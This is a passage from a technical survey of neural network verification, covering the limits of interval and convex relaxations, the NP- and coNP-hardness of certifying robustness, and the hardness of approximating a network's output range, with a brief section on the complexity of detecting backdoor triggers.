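is 0 up to a, rises to 1 at a + w, and stays there. For any r below 1, a network can use one such step in each gap between neighbouring balls and alternately add and subtract twice its value. Every step is constant on every ball, so the interval bounds there are exactly −1 or +1. The theorem is therefore a result about depth, not about interval analysis of deep networks.

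### Which functions each relaxation can bound exactly

The three-point theorem does not hold for tighter relaxations. On [−ε, ε], the upper lines for ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are (x + ε)/2 and (−x + ε)/2, which add up to ε. Linear bounds therefore yield the exact minimum of 1 − |x|, which is 1 − ε, and certify all three points at every radius below 1.

In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader and colleagues ask which continuous piecewise linear functions each relaxation can bound exactly. A "yes" in the table means that for every function of that kind, some ReLU network computes the function, and applying the relaxation to that network gives the function's exact range on every box.

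| Functions | Intervals | Linear bounds, lower slope always 0 or always 1 | Triangle | Joint relaxation of a whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input, monotone | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| One input, convex | no | yes | yes | yes |
| One input, any shape | no | open | open | yes |
| Several inputs, even if monotone and convex | no | no | no | not covered |

Interval analysis can give exact bounds for monotone functions because such a function is a sum of steps that all rise or all fall. Every step then reaches its minimum at the same end of the interval, so adding the separate bounds loses no precision.

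For convex functions, the triangle gives exact bounds for more networks than linear bounds do. The function |x| also equals −x + 2·ReLU(x). On [−1, 1], a lower slope of 0 gives this expression a lower bound of −1, while the triangle gives the exact value, 0. Baader and colleagues consider networks with one hidden layer in which each ReLU can be active to the left or to the right of its breakpoint, so the number of possible choices of directions doubles with each additional ReLU. With the lower slope fixed at 0, only one of these choices gives exact bounds for a given convex function, but the triangle gives exact bounds for all of them.

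The signs of the weights also matter in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update an internal state, so imprecision can grow at every step. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, study updates in which the new state is a multiple of the old state plus a term from the input. If each component of the state has its own non-negative multiplier, as in the language model architecture Mamba, the recurrence adds no imprecision beyond what is already in the bounds on the multipliers and input terms.

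When a state rotates, however, interval bounds can grow far beyond the values it can reach. In one of Xie and Alanwar's examples, each update turns a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees, shrinks it by about 15% and adds an input of size at most ε. The true state stays within about 4.7ε of the origin. But interval analysis must enclose each turned box in a larger upright one, so after 50 steps its bounds on each coordinate reach about ±22,700ε. Discs avoid this growth because they keep their shape when turned, and their radius here stays below 4.7ε.

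### The maximum of two inputs

The triangle's failure with several inputs already occurs for max(x, y), which a network can compute as y + ReLU(x − y). On the unit square, x − y ranges from −1 to 1, and the triangle's upper line gives

max(x, y) ≤ y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2

The right-hand side reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, although the true maximum is 1. The exact range is trivial to find without a relaxation, since the function is largest at the upper corner of any box and smallest at the lower corner.

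Baader and colleagues prove that no other ReLU network for max(x, y) avoids the problem. Any finite network divides its inputs into finitely many regions, so near some point on the diagonal x = y, every neuron either stays active, stays inactive or switches exactly on the diagonal. Near that point, Baader and colleagues replace the network step by step with a single ReLU and a linear term, without loosening the bounds from the triangle relaxation. The result must be y + ReLU(x − y), up to a shift and a change of scale, and the calculation above shows that its upper bound is too high.

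The neighbourhood can be very small, and the proof guarantees only a correspondingly small error. Under the interval universal approximation theorem, networks can still approximate max(x, y) with bounds within any δ > 0. Verifiers also avoid taking a maximum over the rival classes, because they compare the correct class with each rival separately.

### Relaxing whole layers together

A relaxation that treats several neurons jointly can bound max(x, y) exactly. For the network y + ReLU(x − y) on the unit square, it can include the constraint ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, which gives the correct upper bound of 1. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) asked in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* whether such relaxations can give exact bounds for every ReLU network. They have since formalised all their proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

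They consider the tightest possible layerwise relaxation, which takes the convex hull of each layer's inputs and outputs, with all neurons together. It still fails on a network with one input x in [−1, 1]:

u₁ = ReLU(x + 1), u₂ = ReLU(x), f(x) = 2|u₁ − 1| + 2|u₂ − 0.5|

Each absolute value takes two more ReLUs. As x rises from −1 to 1, the point (u₁, u₂) moves in straight lines from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). The smallest value of f along this path is 1. The convex hull of the path also contains (1, 0.5), the midpoint between its endpoints, where the formula for f gives 0. The relaxation links only neighbouring layers, so the later layers cannot exclude this point. The relaxation therefore gives a lower bound of 0 instead of 1, and multiplying f by a large constant can make this error arbitrarily large.

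A relaxation can also span several layers at once. Mao and colleagues show that this does not help in general, even if it spans 99% of the layers. They separate two parts of the network with layers that copy their inputs. With enough of these layers, no group of layers that the relaxation covers includes neurons from both parts, so it cannot use the connection between them. Only a relaxation that spans the entire network is always exact. They call this result the universal convex barrier, and it also holds for sigmoid and tanh.

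### Exact bounds after rewriting the network

The failing network is an inconvenient way to write a simple function. On [−1, 1], it computes

f(x) = 1 + 2·ReLU(−x) + 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

and for this version even interval analysis gives the exact lower bound, 1. Mao and colleagues prove that a suitable rewriting always exists. For any ReLU network and any fixed convex input region bounded by flat faces, there is an equivalent network on which the optimal layerwise relaxation is exact.

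Their proof adds a few neurons at the end. If m and n are the smallest and largest values of the output y on the region, the new network returns

m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − n)

This leaves outputs between m and n unchanged and clips those outside. The joint relaxation uses the fact that the difference between the two ReLU terms is between 0 and n − m, so its bounds are exactly m and n. But adding these neurons requires already knowing the exact range, so the theorem gives no new way to find it.

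Mao and colleagues present this result as something no single-neuron relaxation can achieve. The comparison is uneven, because Baader and colleagues require exact bounds on every box at once, while this rewriting works for one chosen region. For one region, plain interval analysis can do the same with a nested version of the cut-off:

n − ReLU(n − m − ReLU(y − m))

Any sound bounds on y contain m and n, and the interval rules then give exactly [m, n] for the output. The function max(x, y) is better evidence that joint relaxations have an advantage. The network y + ReLU(x − y) computes it with one hidden layer, so the joint relaxation is exact on every box. No network that computes max(x, y) makes the triangle relaxation exact on every box.

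This advantage can reduce the number of cases in branch and bound. For the maximum of d inputs, Mao and colleagues show that splitting until every neuron is decided produces 2^(d−1) cases, or 512 for ten inputs. The joint relaxation needs no splits. A verifier that only has to prove a positive margin may stop splitting earlier, so the reduction could be smaller in a robustness proof.

*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) limits the computation needed for joint relaxations by using a heuristic to select a small subset of neurons and computing joint bounds only for those.

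### The convex relaxation barrier in experiments

Before these theorems, the main evidence for a limit was experimental. In 2019, Salman and colleagues showed that many existing verifiers, including those based on dual optimisation problems, could do no better than the best layer-by-layer relaxation of individual activations, which for ReLU networks is the full triangle relaxation. They called this limit a convex relaxation barrier and measured its effect by solving the triangle relaxation exactly.

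The table compares two of their MNIST networks at ε = 0.1, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies or for which a counterexample exists.

| | Trained against attacks | Trained for certification |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound from attacks | 15.9% | 13.4% |
| Robust error according to exact search | between 16.3% and 34.4% | 14.5% |
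| Upper bound from the full triangle relaxation | 61.6% | 17.2% |
| Upper bound from a faster linear method | 71.3% | 18.3% |

For the network trained against attacks, exact search gives only a range because it reached its one-hour limit on some images. Even the top of that range is far below the triangle's 61.6%, so most of the gap comes from the relaxation. For the network trained for certification, the triangle's bound is within three percentage points of the true value. Salman and colleagues therefore noted that the barrier need not prevent certified training, which can produce networks on which a loose relaxation works well.

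### Do the theorems explain the accuracy gap?

Networks that verifiers can certify are much less accurate than ordinary ones. Mirman and colleagues write that their results explain this gap, but the theorems don't match well with how researchers measure it. Benchmarks fix a radius, usually well below the one at which balls around different classes touch. On CIFAR-10, the common radius of 8/255 is less than a third of the touching radius for even the closest training images of different classes, according to Yang and colleagues' measurements. The three-point theorem therefore rules out nothing there. The theorem on alternating points does apply at fixed radii, but only to networks with one hidden layer, and the networks in these experiments have more.

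The theorems on tighter relaxations have the same limitation, because a certificate needs only a positive lower bound on the margin, not an exact one. Baader and colleagues report that, surprisingly, training with intervals has consistently given better results than training with tighter relaxations. We would expect the opposite if the inability to express functions exactly caused the gap. They cite work by Jovanović and colleagues which suggests that tighter relaxations make the training problem harder to optimise. Baader and colleagues therefore suggest only that tighter relaxations might produce better networks if that optimisation problem could be solved. Mao and colleagues make a similar suggestion for joint relaxations and leave the test to future work.

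The data may also limit certified accuracy. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* derives a limit from the Bayes error, the error that even the best possible classifier makes when the same input can belong to more than one class. This limit would apply to any verifier, however precise. It is less clear how much the limit matters for standard image benchmarks, because Yang and colleagues found that their classes are separated.

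A theorem could explain the gap better if it showed that certifying realistic data at a fixed radius requires a much larger network than classifying the same data robustly. The impossibility theorems give no such bound. The example with two ReLUs suggests that certification may also require steeper slopes, since certifying a radius of 0.99 takes slopes of 50 in that example, while the robust function 1 − |x| needs only slopes of 1.

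## Hardness proofs: the complexity of verifying a given network

Exact search avoids the errors of convex relaxations but can take exponential time, and there is strong evidence that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. For ReLU networks, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete and deciding whether the network is robust is coNP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for either problem exists only if P = NP. Both results hold even for networks with one hidden layer and two classes.

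### Short evidence for a counterexample

Katz and colleagues stated the NP-completeness result in their 2017 paper on Reluplex. They argued that the problem is in NP because a counterexample can be checked by running the network. Sälzer and Lange point out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022) that the counterexample must also be short, and that Katz and colleagues did not show that one can always be written with few enough digits.

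Sälzer and Lange guess the activation pattern instead, which leaves only a linear program to solve. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one whose length is polynomial in the length of the program. So if a counterexample exists, a short one exists, and it can still serve as the evidence. The same argument works for every piecewise linear activation if we guess which linear piece each neuron uses.

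### The first hardness proof and its repair

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying a network is hard by reducing 3SAT to it. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. An input can also take any value in between, so the reduction has to exclude those values.

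For this purpose, Katz and colleagues required

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

to lie between 0 and a small number ε, and claimed that x would then be within ε of 0 or 1. But x = ½ also meets the requirement, because both terms are 0 there. Sälzer and Lange replace the expression with

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. They note that Katz and colleagues repaired this step in a later version of their own paper. The conference version of Sälzer and Lange's work, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), already included hardness for a single hidden layer.

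### A reduction with four ReLUs per clause

In July 2026, Soltanalian published a reduction that is easy to check by hand. For the clause "x₁ or x₂ or x₃", the network computes

F(x) = ⅔ · [ReLU(x₁ − ½) + ReLU(x₂ − ½) + ReLU(x₃ − ½)] − ReLU((x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/3 − ⅓)

If the clause contains "not x₁", then 1 − x₁ takes the place of x₁ throughout. The table gives the output at four inputs.

| Input | First three ReLUs, times ⅔ | Fourth ReLU | F(x) |
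|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (½, ½, ½) | 0 | 1/6 | −1/6 |

A true clause contributes exactly 1/3, because the fourth ReLU removes the surplus when more than one literal is true. A false clause contributes 0. For a formula with C clauses, the network adds up the outputs of all the clauses, and its maximum over all inputs between 0 and 1 is

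(C − u)/3

where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false.

This formula is correct only if fractional inputs can't produce a larger output than assignments do. They can't, because rounding every input to 0 or 1, with ½ rounding up, never lowers the output of any clause, so some assignment achieves the maximum. To prove this, let L be the average value of a clause's three literals, and let D be the sum of the distances from its three inputs to the nearest whole number. The clause's output is min(L, ⅓) − D/3. If the clause is true after rounding, its output becomes ⅓, the largest possible value. If it is false, each literal's value before rounding was equal to its input's distance to the nearest whole number, so L was D/3 and the output was at most 0. After rounding, the output is exactly 0. For example, (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) gives about −0.07 and rounds to (0, 0, 0),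 which gives 0.

### From formulas to robustness

The inputs between 0 and 1 form the ε-ball around (½, …, ½) with ε = ½. Let the correct class have the constant score (C − ½)/3 and the rival class the score F(x). The margin at the centre is C/2 − 1/6, which is positive. If the formula is satisfiable, the margin falls to −1/6 somewhere in the ball. If the formula is unsatisfiable, F never exceeds (C − 1)/3 and the margin is at least 1/6 everywhere. The network is therefore robust exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. Since deciding unsatisfiability is coNP-complete, so is deciding robustness.

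For example, three variables give eight clauses, one for each choice of which variables to negate. Every assignment makes exactly one of these clauses false, so the maximum of F is 7/3 and the smallest margin is 1/6. Replacing the clause that is false at (0, 0, 0) with a copy of one of the others makes all eight clauses true at that point, where F is 8/3 and the margin is −1/6. Both networks have 32 ReLUs and differ only in the weights for one clause, but only the first is robust.

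The triangle relaxation does not distinguish these networks. At the centre of the ball, it allows each of a clause's first three ReLUs to output ¼, while the fourth outputs 1/6. This gives ⅔ · ¾ − 1/6 = 1/3, the same value as for a true clause. The relaxation's lower bound on the margin is therefore at most −1/6 for every formula, and the verifier has to split neurons.

A smaller ε does not by itself make verification easier. A problem with ε = 0.5 can be turned into an equivalent one with ε = 0.005 by changing only the first layer's weights and biases, so that the network stretches its inputs by a factor of 100 around the centre.

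### Restrictions on the network

The table lists restrictions on a network and how each one affects the search for an input that produces a given kind of output. In every case the arithmetic is exact.

| Restriction | Complexity |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer and one output | NP-complete |
| Every weight and bias is −c, 0 or d, for fixed positive c and d | NP-complete |
| At most four neurons per hidden layer | NP-complete |
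| One input, any number of layers | NP-complete |
| Fixed number of inputs and layers | polynomial time |
| Fixed number of ReLUs | polynomial time |
| One neuron per hidden layer | polynomial time |
| Only identity activations | polynomial time |

Sälzer and Lange proved the result on three weight values to answer the objection that hardness might depend on unusual combinations of weights. Their network has eight layers. The proof places conditions on many outputs at once, so it applies to the general reachability problem, in which inputs and outputs must meet given linear conditions, and not directly to robustness.

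For a fixed number of ReLUs, a verifier can try every activation pattern in polynomial time, however many inputs the network has.

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, proved the result for four neurons per layer. They also list three neurons per layer as NP-complete, citing a companion paper, and leave the case of two neurons open. A narrow network can be hard to verify because each layer can do one step of a computation, so depth can make up for narrow layers.

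### Few inputs

A network with few inputs has far fewer possible activation patterns than its number of neurons suggests. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, analyse the obvious algorithm, which lists every region of the input space where the network is affine and solves a linear program on each. With d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons, the algorithm takes time about n^(hd) times a polynomial in the size of the network's description. For five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, n^(hd) is about 10^51, which is far below the 2^300 (about 10^90) conceivable patterns but still too large for the algorithm to be practical.

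The exponent contains d, so each additional input multiplies the running time by n^h. Verification would be fixed-parameter tractable if it had an algorithm with a running time such as 2^d · n³, in which d affects only the first factor. Froese and colleagues show that it almost certainly isn't, even with one hidden layer. They assume the exponential time hypothesis, which is that solving 3SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Under this hypothesis, the exponent must grow in proportion to the number of inputs for any fixed depth, and in proportion to the depth for any fixed number of inputs. The listing algorithm is therefore close to the best possible in the worst case.

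The proof for one hidden layer starts from a graph whose nodes each have one of k colours. The problem is to decide whether the graph contains k nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to one another. This is hard even when k is small compared with the graph. The network has only k inputs, one per colour, and each input selects a node when its value is close to that node's number. A few ReLUs produce a spike of height 1 at each of these numbers.

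The network must also check that each pair of selected nodes is connected. A single hidden layer can apply a spike to the sum of two inputs, so the sum has to identify the pair. If the red nodes are numbered 1 and 2 and the blue nodes 3 and 4, two pairs have the same sum, because 1 + 4 = 2 + 3. With 1 and 2 for red and 4 and 8 for blue, the sums are 5, 9, 6 and 10, all different. Froese and colleagues choose numbers whose pairwise sums are all different and add a spike for every edge of the graph. With three colours, the network's maximum is 6 if the graph has three nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to each other, with one point for each node and one for each edge, and at most 5 otherwise.

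Each additional hidden layer moves the problem to a higher level of the W-hierarchy, a series of classes that measures how far a problem is from being fixed-parameter tractable. If the depth is unlimited, the problem is NP-hard even with one input. That input is a long number, and successive layers extract its digits, which later layers use as separate inputs. The graph of such a network can have exponentially many pieces.

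### Other norms and other activations

The problem stays hard when the perturbation is measured in another norm. In every standard p-norm, including the Euclidean and Manhattan norms, the ball of radius n/2 around (½, …, ½) contains the whole cube of inputs between 0 and 1. An extra layer can replace each input coordinate x with ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which moves points outside the cube to its surface. With this layer in front, Soltanalian's network has a counterexample in the ball exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

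The same layer can be used to prove that even a rough estimate of the smallest harmful perturbation is hard to compute. The proof adds an input t that starts at 0, and adds ReLU(t − R) to the rival's score for some large number R. If the formula is satisfiable, changing each input by at most ½ can alter the class; otherwise, t has to exceed R. An algorithm that always estimated the smallest perturbation to within a factor of 2R could therefore solve 3SAT. R can have as many digits as the network has neurons, so unless P = NP, the problem stays hard even if the estimate is allowed to be off by an exponentially large factor.

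Another way to prove robustness uses the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. If the margin is 0.6 and its Lipschitz constant is 20, every input closer than 0.03 to the original input has the same class. But Froese and colleagues prove that computing this constant exactly is NP-hard for every p-norm, even with one hidden layer. They found an exception for networks whose weights after the first layer are all non-negative, which makes the output a convex function of the input. For these networks, an algorithm can compute the constant in polynomial time under the Manhattan norm, and in time exponential only in the number of inputs under the maximum norm.

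Smooth activations such as tanh make the exact problem harder because it then involves equations with exponentials. Bournez and colleagues note that whether any algorithm can always solve these equations depends on contested hypotheses, so they study a version with a tolerance δ. The verifier must answer "yes" if some output is within δ of the target region and "no" if every output is more than 2δ away. Otherwise, either answer is acceptable. This version is NP-complete for tanh, sigmoid and most other common activations, even with only six neurons per layer.

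### Random noise on the weights

Networks built from formulas have very regular weights, such as 1 and −½, so the hardness might depend on this regularity and disappear under a little random noise. Noise has this effect in linear programming, where the simplex method can take exponential time on specially built problems but takes polynomial time on average after small random changes to them.

Soltanalian proves that Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, does not help in this way. An adversary first chooses a network with weights between −1 and 1. Every weight and bias then receives independent noise of this size and is clipped and rounded. Unless NP is contained in BPP, no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time on the noisy versions of every such network. BPP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial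 time with an error probability of at most 1/3, and most complexity theorists believe that it does not contain NP. The theorem holds even for networks with one hidden layer in which each neuron has at most three inputs.

Noise on thousands of weights could easily outweigh the effect of one false clause, which changes the network's maximum by only 1/3. Soltanalian therefore uses a theorem by Håstad, which implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. For a formula with C clauses, the maximum is then either C/3 or at most 0.3C. A threshold halfway between these values is C/60, or about 0.017C, from each. Soltanalian's upper bound on the effect of the noise averages about 0.009C. Both quantities grow in proportion to C, so the noise almost never changes the answer. With at least 64 clauses, the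 probability that it does is below 0.04%.

Simulations with up to 128 copies of a small network show why the gap has to grow. When every copy contained a false clause, the bound guaranteed the right answer in half of the trials at a noise level of about 0.0011, regardless of the number of copies. When only one copy contained a false clause, that noise level fell from about 0.0012 with a single copy to 0.0000085 with 128.

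The noise level in the theorem is only about 0.05% of the largest allowed weight. Soltanalian calls the constant conservative, but the theorem leaves open whether much stronger noise would make verification easy on average.

### Networks applied repeatedly

A network that controls a vehicle runs many times, and each output affects the next input. Bournez and colleagues study a simple version of this, in which a network N with four inputs, four outputs and four neurons per layer repeatedly takes its own output as input. They ask whether some starting point in a given box reaches a target region within T steps.

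The complexity depends on how T is written. If T is written as a row of T marks, the problem is NP-complete. If T is written as an ordinary number, a few digits can stand for a very long run. For example, a controller that acts 100 times a second takes 8,640,000 steps in a day, a number with only seven digits. This version is complete for NEXP, the class of problems whose evidence may be exponentially long. NEXP provably contains problems outside NP, so this version has no polynomial-time algorithm, even if P = NP. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable even if there is only one possible starting point, meaning that no algorithm can always answer it correctly.

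The proof builds a network that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The network stores the machine's memory, a string of zeros and ones, as a number in base 4, with the digit 1 for each zero and the digit 3 for each one. For example, the string 011 becomes 0.133 in base 4, or about 0.484. The number lies between 0.25 and 0.5 if its first digit is 1, and between 0.75 and 1 if its first digit is 3. The gap between these intervals lets a continuous function read the digit.

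Most numbers in the starting box contain other digits and do not represent any memory. If one of these numbers led to the target region, the result could be a false "yes." Bournez and colleagues prevent this by using one of the four coordinates to record invalid digits. Once the simulation reads one, that coordinate becomes positive and never returns to zero. The target region includes only points where it is zero.

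### Backdoors and faulty weights

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) classifies several other questions that a safety engineer might ask about a ReLU network.

| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Can the output never fall when a chosen input rises? | coNP-complete |
| Is the output independent of the secret part of the input? | coNP-complete |
| Does some trigger force a chosen class on every input? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
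| Can faulty weights within given limits lead to an unsafe output? | ∃ℝ-complete |

The two coNP-complete questions are as hard as proving robustness, and Wurm shows that existing kinds of verifier can answer them after a simple translation.

The question about triggers concerns backdoors. An attacker who controls the training data can make a network choose a certain class whenever a small patch of fixed pixels appears in the image. To find such a backdoor, a verifier must decide whether *there is* a patch for which *every* image containing it receives that class. Problems of this form, "there is" followed by "every", make up the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ. Most complexity theorists believe that some problems in Σ₂ᵖ can't be solved in polynomial time, even with polynomially many calls to a robustness verifier. If they are right, detecting backdoors is one of these problems.

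Wurm's proof assumes that each pixel of the patch comes from a finite list of values. If the pixels can take any real value, the proof fails, because a value of ½ makes both a variable and its negation count as false. Some backdoor detectors search over continuous values, and Wurm suggests that this may be one reason they report triggers that nobody planted. The complexity of the continuous problem remains open.

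When the weights are known, each neuron multiplies unknown values by constants, so all the conditions are linear under a fixed activation pattern. If the weights may be faulty, they are unknown too, and the network multiplies unknowns by each other. For instance, a path with weights p and q turns the input 1 into pq, so requiring an output of 1 gives the equation pq = 1. By combining such equations, Wurm shows that the problem with faulty weights is complete for the existential theory of the reals (∃ℝ). This is the class of problems that can be reduced in polynomial time to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It contains NP and is probably larger.

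The result holds even for networks without ReLUs, whose ordinary verification takes polynomial time, and even if each weight can vary only within a very narrow interval. Unless ∃ℝ = NP, the problem therefore has no polynomial-size encoding as a mixed-integer program, so adding the weights to such a program as variables cannot work in general. However, the proof relies on networks that use one stored weight in two places, as convolutional networks do. Wurm leaves open the cases in which each weight is used only once or only one weight is faulty.

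Soltanalian's noise, by contrast, changes the weights once, before verification begins. The verifier then takes the new weights as input, and the problem stays in coNP.

### Trained networks

These theorems show that if P ≠ NP, every exact algorithm is slow on some networks, and the proofs build such networks from formulas. The theorems don't predict how long it takes to verify a network trained on real data. In Soltanalian's construction, every ReLU is undecided on the ε-ball, but in one of Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST networks, an average of only 121 neurons were undecided. Soltanalian notes that polynomial-time algorithms remain possible for networks with special architectures, a limited number of undecided neurons, or large margins produced by training.

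A small number of undecided neurons doesn't fully explain why some trained networks are easy to verify. With 121 undecided neurons, there are up to 2^121, or about 3 × 10^36, activation patterns, yet Tjeng and colleagues' solver took only seconds per image. It could rule out nearly all of the patterns without examining them individually, and the hardness theorems do not show which trained networks allow this.

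## Hardness proofs: approximating a network's range and building interval approximators

Exact verification of ReLU networks is coNP-complete. Wang and colleagues prove that even approximating a network's output range is hard, unlike many hard problems that become easy when an approximate answer is enough. It is hard even if the allowed error is only slightly smaller than the error of a blind guess. So unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can turn every network into one with nearly exact interval bounds.

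### Range approximation

Let f be a network that takes m inputs between 0 and 1 and returns a number between 0 and 1. Let l and u be its smallest and largest outputs over the unit cube. Range approximation is the problem of finding numbers a ≤ b such that a is within δ of l and b is within δ of u. It requires less than δ-interval approximation because it concerns only one box, the unit cube, and any method can be used to find the numbers.

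Wang and colleagues prove a dichotomy:

- If δ is at least 1/2, the answer a = b = 1/2 is always correct, because l and u lie between 0 and 1.
- If δ is below 1/2, the problem is both NP-hard and coNP-hard.

Range approximation outputs numbers rather than a yes-or-no answer, so "NP-hard" here means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.5 requires no computation, but guaranteeing at most 0.499 is at least as hard as solving 3SAT.

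Many other NP-hard problems have fast algorithms whose solutions are guaranteed to be within a fixed factor of the best one. One example is finding the smallest set of nodes that touches every edge of a graph. A simple algorithm starts with an empty set, then repeatedly picks an edge that the set doesn't touch yet and adds both of its ends. Any valid set must contain at least one end of each picked edge, so the result is at most twice as large as necessary.

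Wang and colleagues write the condition on a and b as the two inclusions that define δ-interval approximation. This condition is slightly weaker than the version above when u − l is less than 2δ. The difference does not affect the hardness proof, because every satisfiable formula in the proof gives a range wider than 2δ.

### A network that evaluates a formula

The NP-hardness proof turns a 3SAT formula with k clauses into a network with one input per variable. A literal is a variable X or its negation. The network represents X by its input x, and "not X" by 1 − x. It then applies three versions of the same squashable activation, each stretched, shifted and rescaled to act as a step:

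| Activation | Applied to | Low input and its output | High input and its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | each literal | at most 0.6 gives −0.2 to −0.1 | at least 0.7 gives 0.5 to 0.6 |
| t₂ | the sum of a clause's three t₁ values | at most 0 gives −1 or less | at least 0.1 gives 1/(2k) to 1/k |
| t₃ | the sum of all t₂ values | at most 0 gives less than 1/2 − δ | at least 0.5 gives more than 1/2 + δ |

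Each activation rises from one level to the other between the low and high inputs. The output of t₃ is always between 0 and 1.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the construction with the formula

(X₁ or not X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₄)

Setting X₁ and X₂ to true and the other two variables to false satisfies it, with exactly one true literal in each clause. The network's input is then (1, 1, 0, 0):

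| | First clause | Second clause |
|---|---|---|
| Literal values | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Sum of t₁ values | at least 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.1 | at least 0.1 |
| Output of t₂ | at least 1/4 | at least 1/4 |

The two clauses add up to at least 1/2, so the network's output is above 1/2 + δ.

If X₁ is false instead, all three literals of the first clause are false. Their t₁ values add up to at most −0.3, so t₂ returns −1 or less. The second clause contributes at most 1/2, so the total is negative and the output is below 1/2 − δ. With k clauses, the total is at most −1 + (k − 1)/k = −1/k whenever one clause is false, so it is negative even if all the other clauses are true.

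The steps don't have to be very steep. With the sigmoid function, stretching the input by a factor of about 39 is enough for t₁. For t₂, the factor is about 36 with two clauses and 152 with a thousand. For t₃, it is about 18 if δ = 0.49 and 28 if δ = 0.499. A squashable activation that approaches its limits extremely slowly could need a factor for t₂ with exponentially many digits. Combining the clauses in pairs, with one activation per pair, avoids this because the factor then no longer depends on k.

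### From real inputs back to assignments

If the formula is satisfiable, the network's maximum output is above 1/2 + δ. The proof must also show that if the formula is unsatisfiable, the output is never above 1/2 − δ, even at fractional inputs. Wang and colleagues prove this by turning any input z with an output above 1/2 − δ into a satisfying assignment.

At such an input, the total that t₃ receives must be positive. Every clause must then have a t₂ value above −1, so its three t₁ values must add up to more than 0. This requires at least one literal with a value above 0.6, because otherwise all three t₁ values would be negative. We then set each variable to true if its input is at least 0.6 and to false otherwise. If the literal above 0.6 is X, then X becomes true. If it is "not X", the input for X is below 0.4, so X becomes false and the literal is true. Either way, the assignment satisfies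 the clause.

The threshold of 0.6 prevents an undecided input from making both a variable and its negation count as true. At 0.5, both literals have the value 0.5, which t₁ treats as false. An input between 0.6 and 0.7 may or may not count as true for t₁, but rounding it up is safe either way. For example, the network above may give a high or a low output on (0.65, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5). If the output is high, the input rounds to the satisfying assignment (1, 1, 0, 0).

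A solution to range approximation shows whether the formula is satisfiable. If it is, b is at least u − δ, which is above 1/2; otherwise, b is at most u + δ, which is at most 1/2.

To prove coNP-hardness, Wang and colleagues build a similar network for formulas that join groups of three literals with "or", and ask whether every assignment makes the formula true. The network 1 − f would also work, because its minimum is at least 1/2 + δ if the original formula is unsatisfiable and below 1/2 − δ otherwise.

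The same construction shows that finding counterexamples is NP-hard for every squashable activation, which extends Katz and colleagues' result for ReLU.

### Why there is no middle ground

The last activation creates the sharp threshold at 1/2. A ReLU network from Wurm shows what happens without it. The network first computes a value for each literal, 2(x − ½) for X and 2(½ − x) for "not X", clipped to [0, 1]. The value γ of a clause is the sum of its three literal values, capped at 1, and the network's output M is the sum of γ over all clauses.

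When the input is an assignment, M is the number of clauses it makes true. For any other input, M is at most the number of clauses that are true after rounding, because γ is 0 for every clause that is false after rounding. So the maximum of M is the largest number of clauses that one assignment can satisfy.

This maximum is easy to estimate roughly. If each of the k clauses contains three different variables, a random assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so some assignment satisfies at least 7k/8 clauses. The maximum therefore lies between 7k/8 and k, and guessing 15k/16 is off by at most k/16. By Håstad's theorem, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error of at most (1/16 − δ)k for any fixed δ > 0, unless P = NP. As a fraction of the largest possible output, the error threshold between trivial and hard is 1/16 here, not 1/2.

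One more ReLU raises it to 1/2:

f(x) = ReLU(M(x) − k + 1)

The maximum of f is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and 0 otherwise. This proves the dichotomy for ReLU networks. Because networks can magnify any gap in this way, a coarse estimate of their range can be as hard to compute as a precise one.

A network with a single hidden layer may be too shallow for this magnifying step. If the outputs of Soltanalian's one-hidden-layer network are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the maximum is 1 for satisfiable formulas and at most slightly above 11/12 for the unsatisfiable formulas in Håstad's theorem. Range approximation with one hidden layer is therefore still NP-hard for δ below 1/24, but this argument does not cover values of δ from 1/24 to 1/2.

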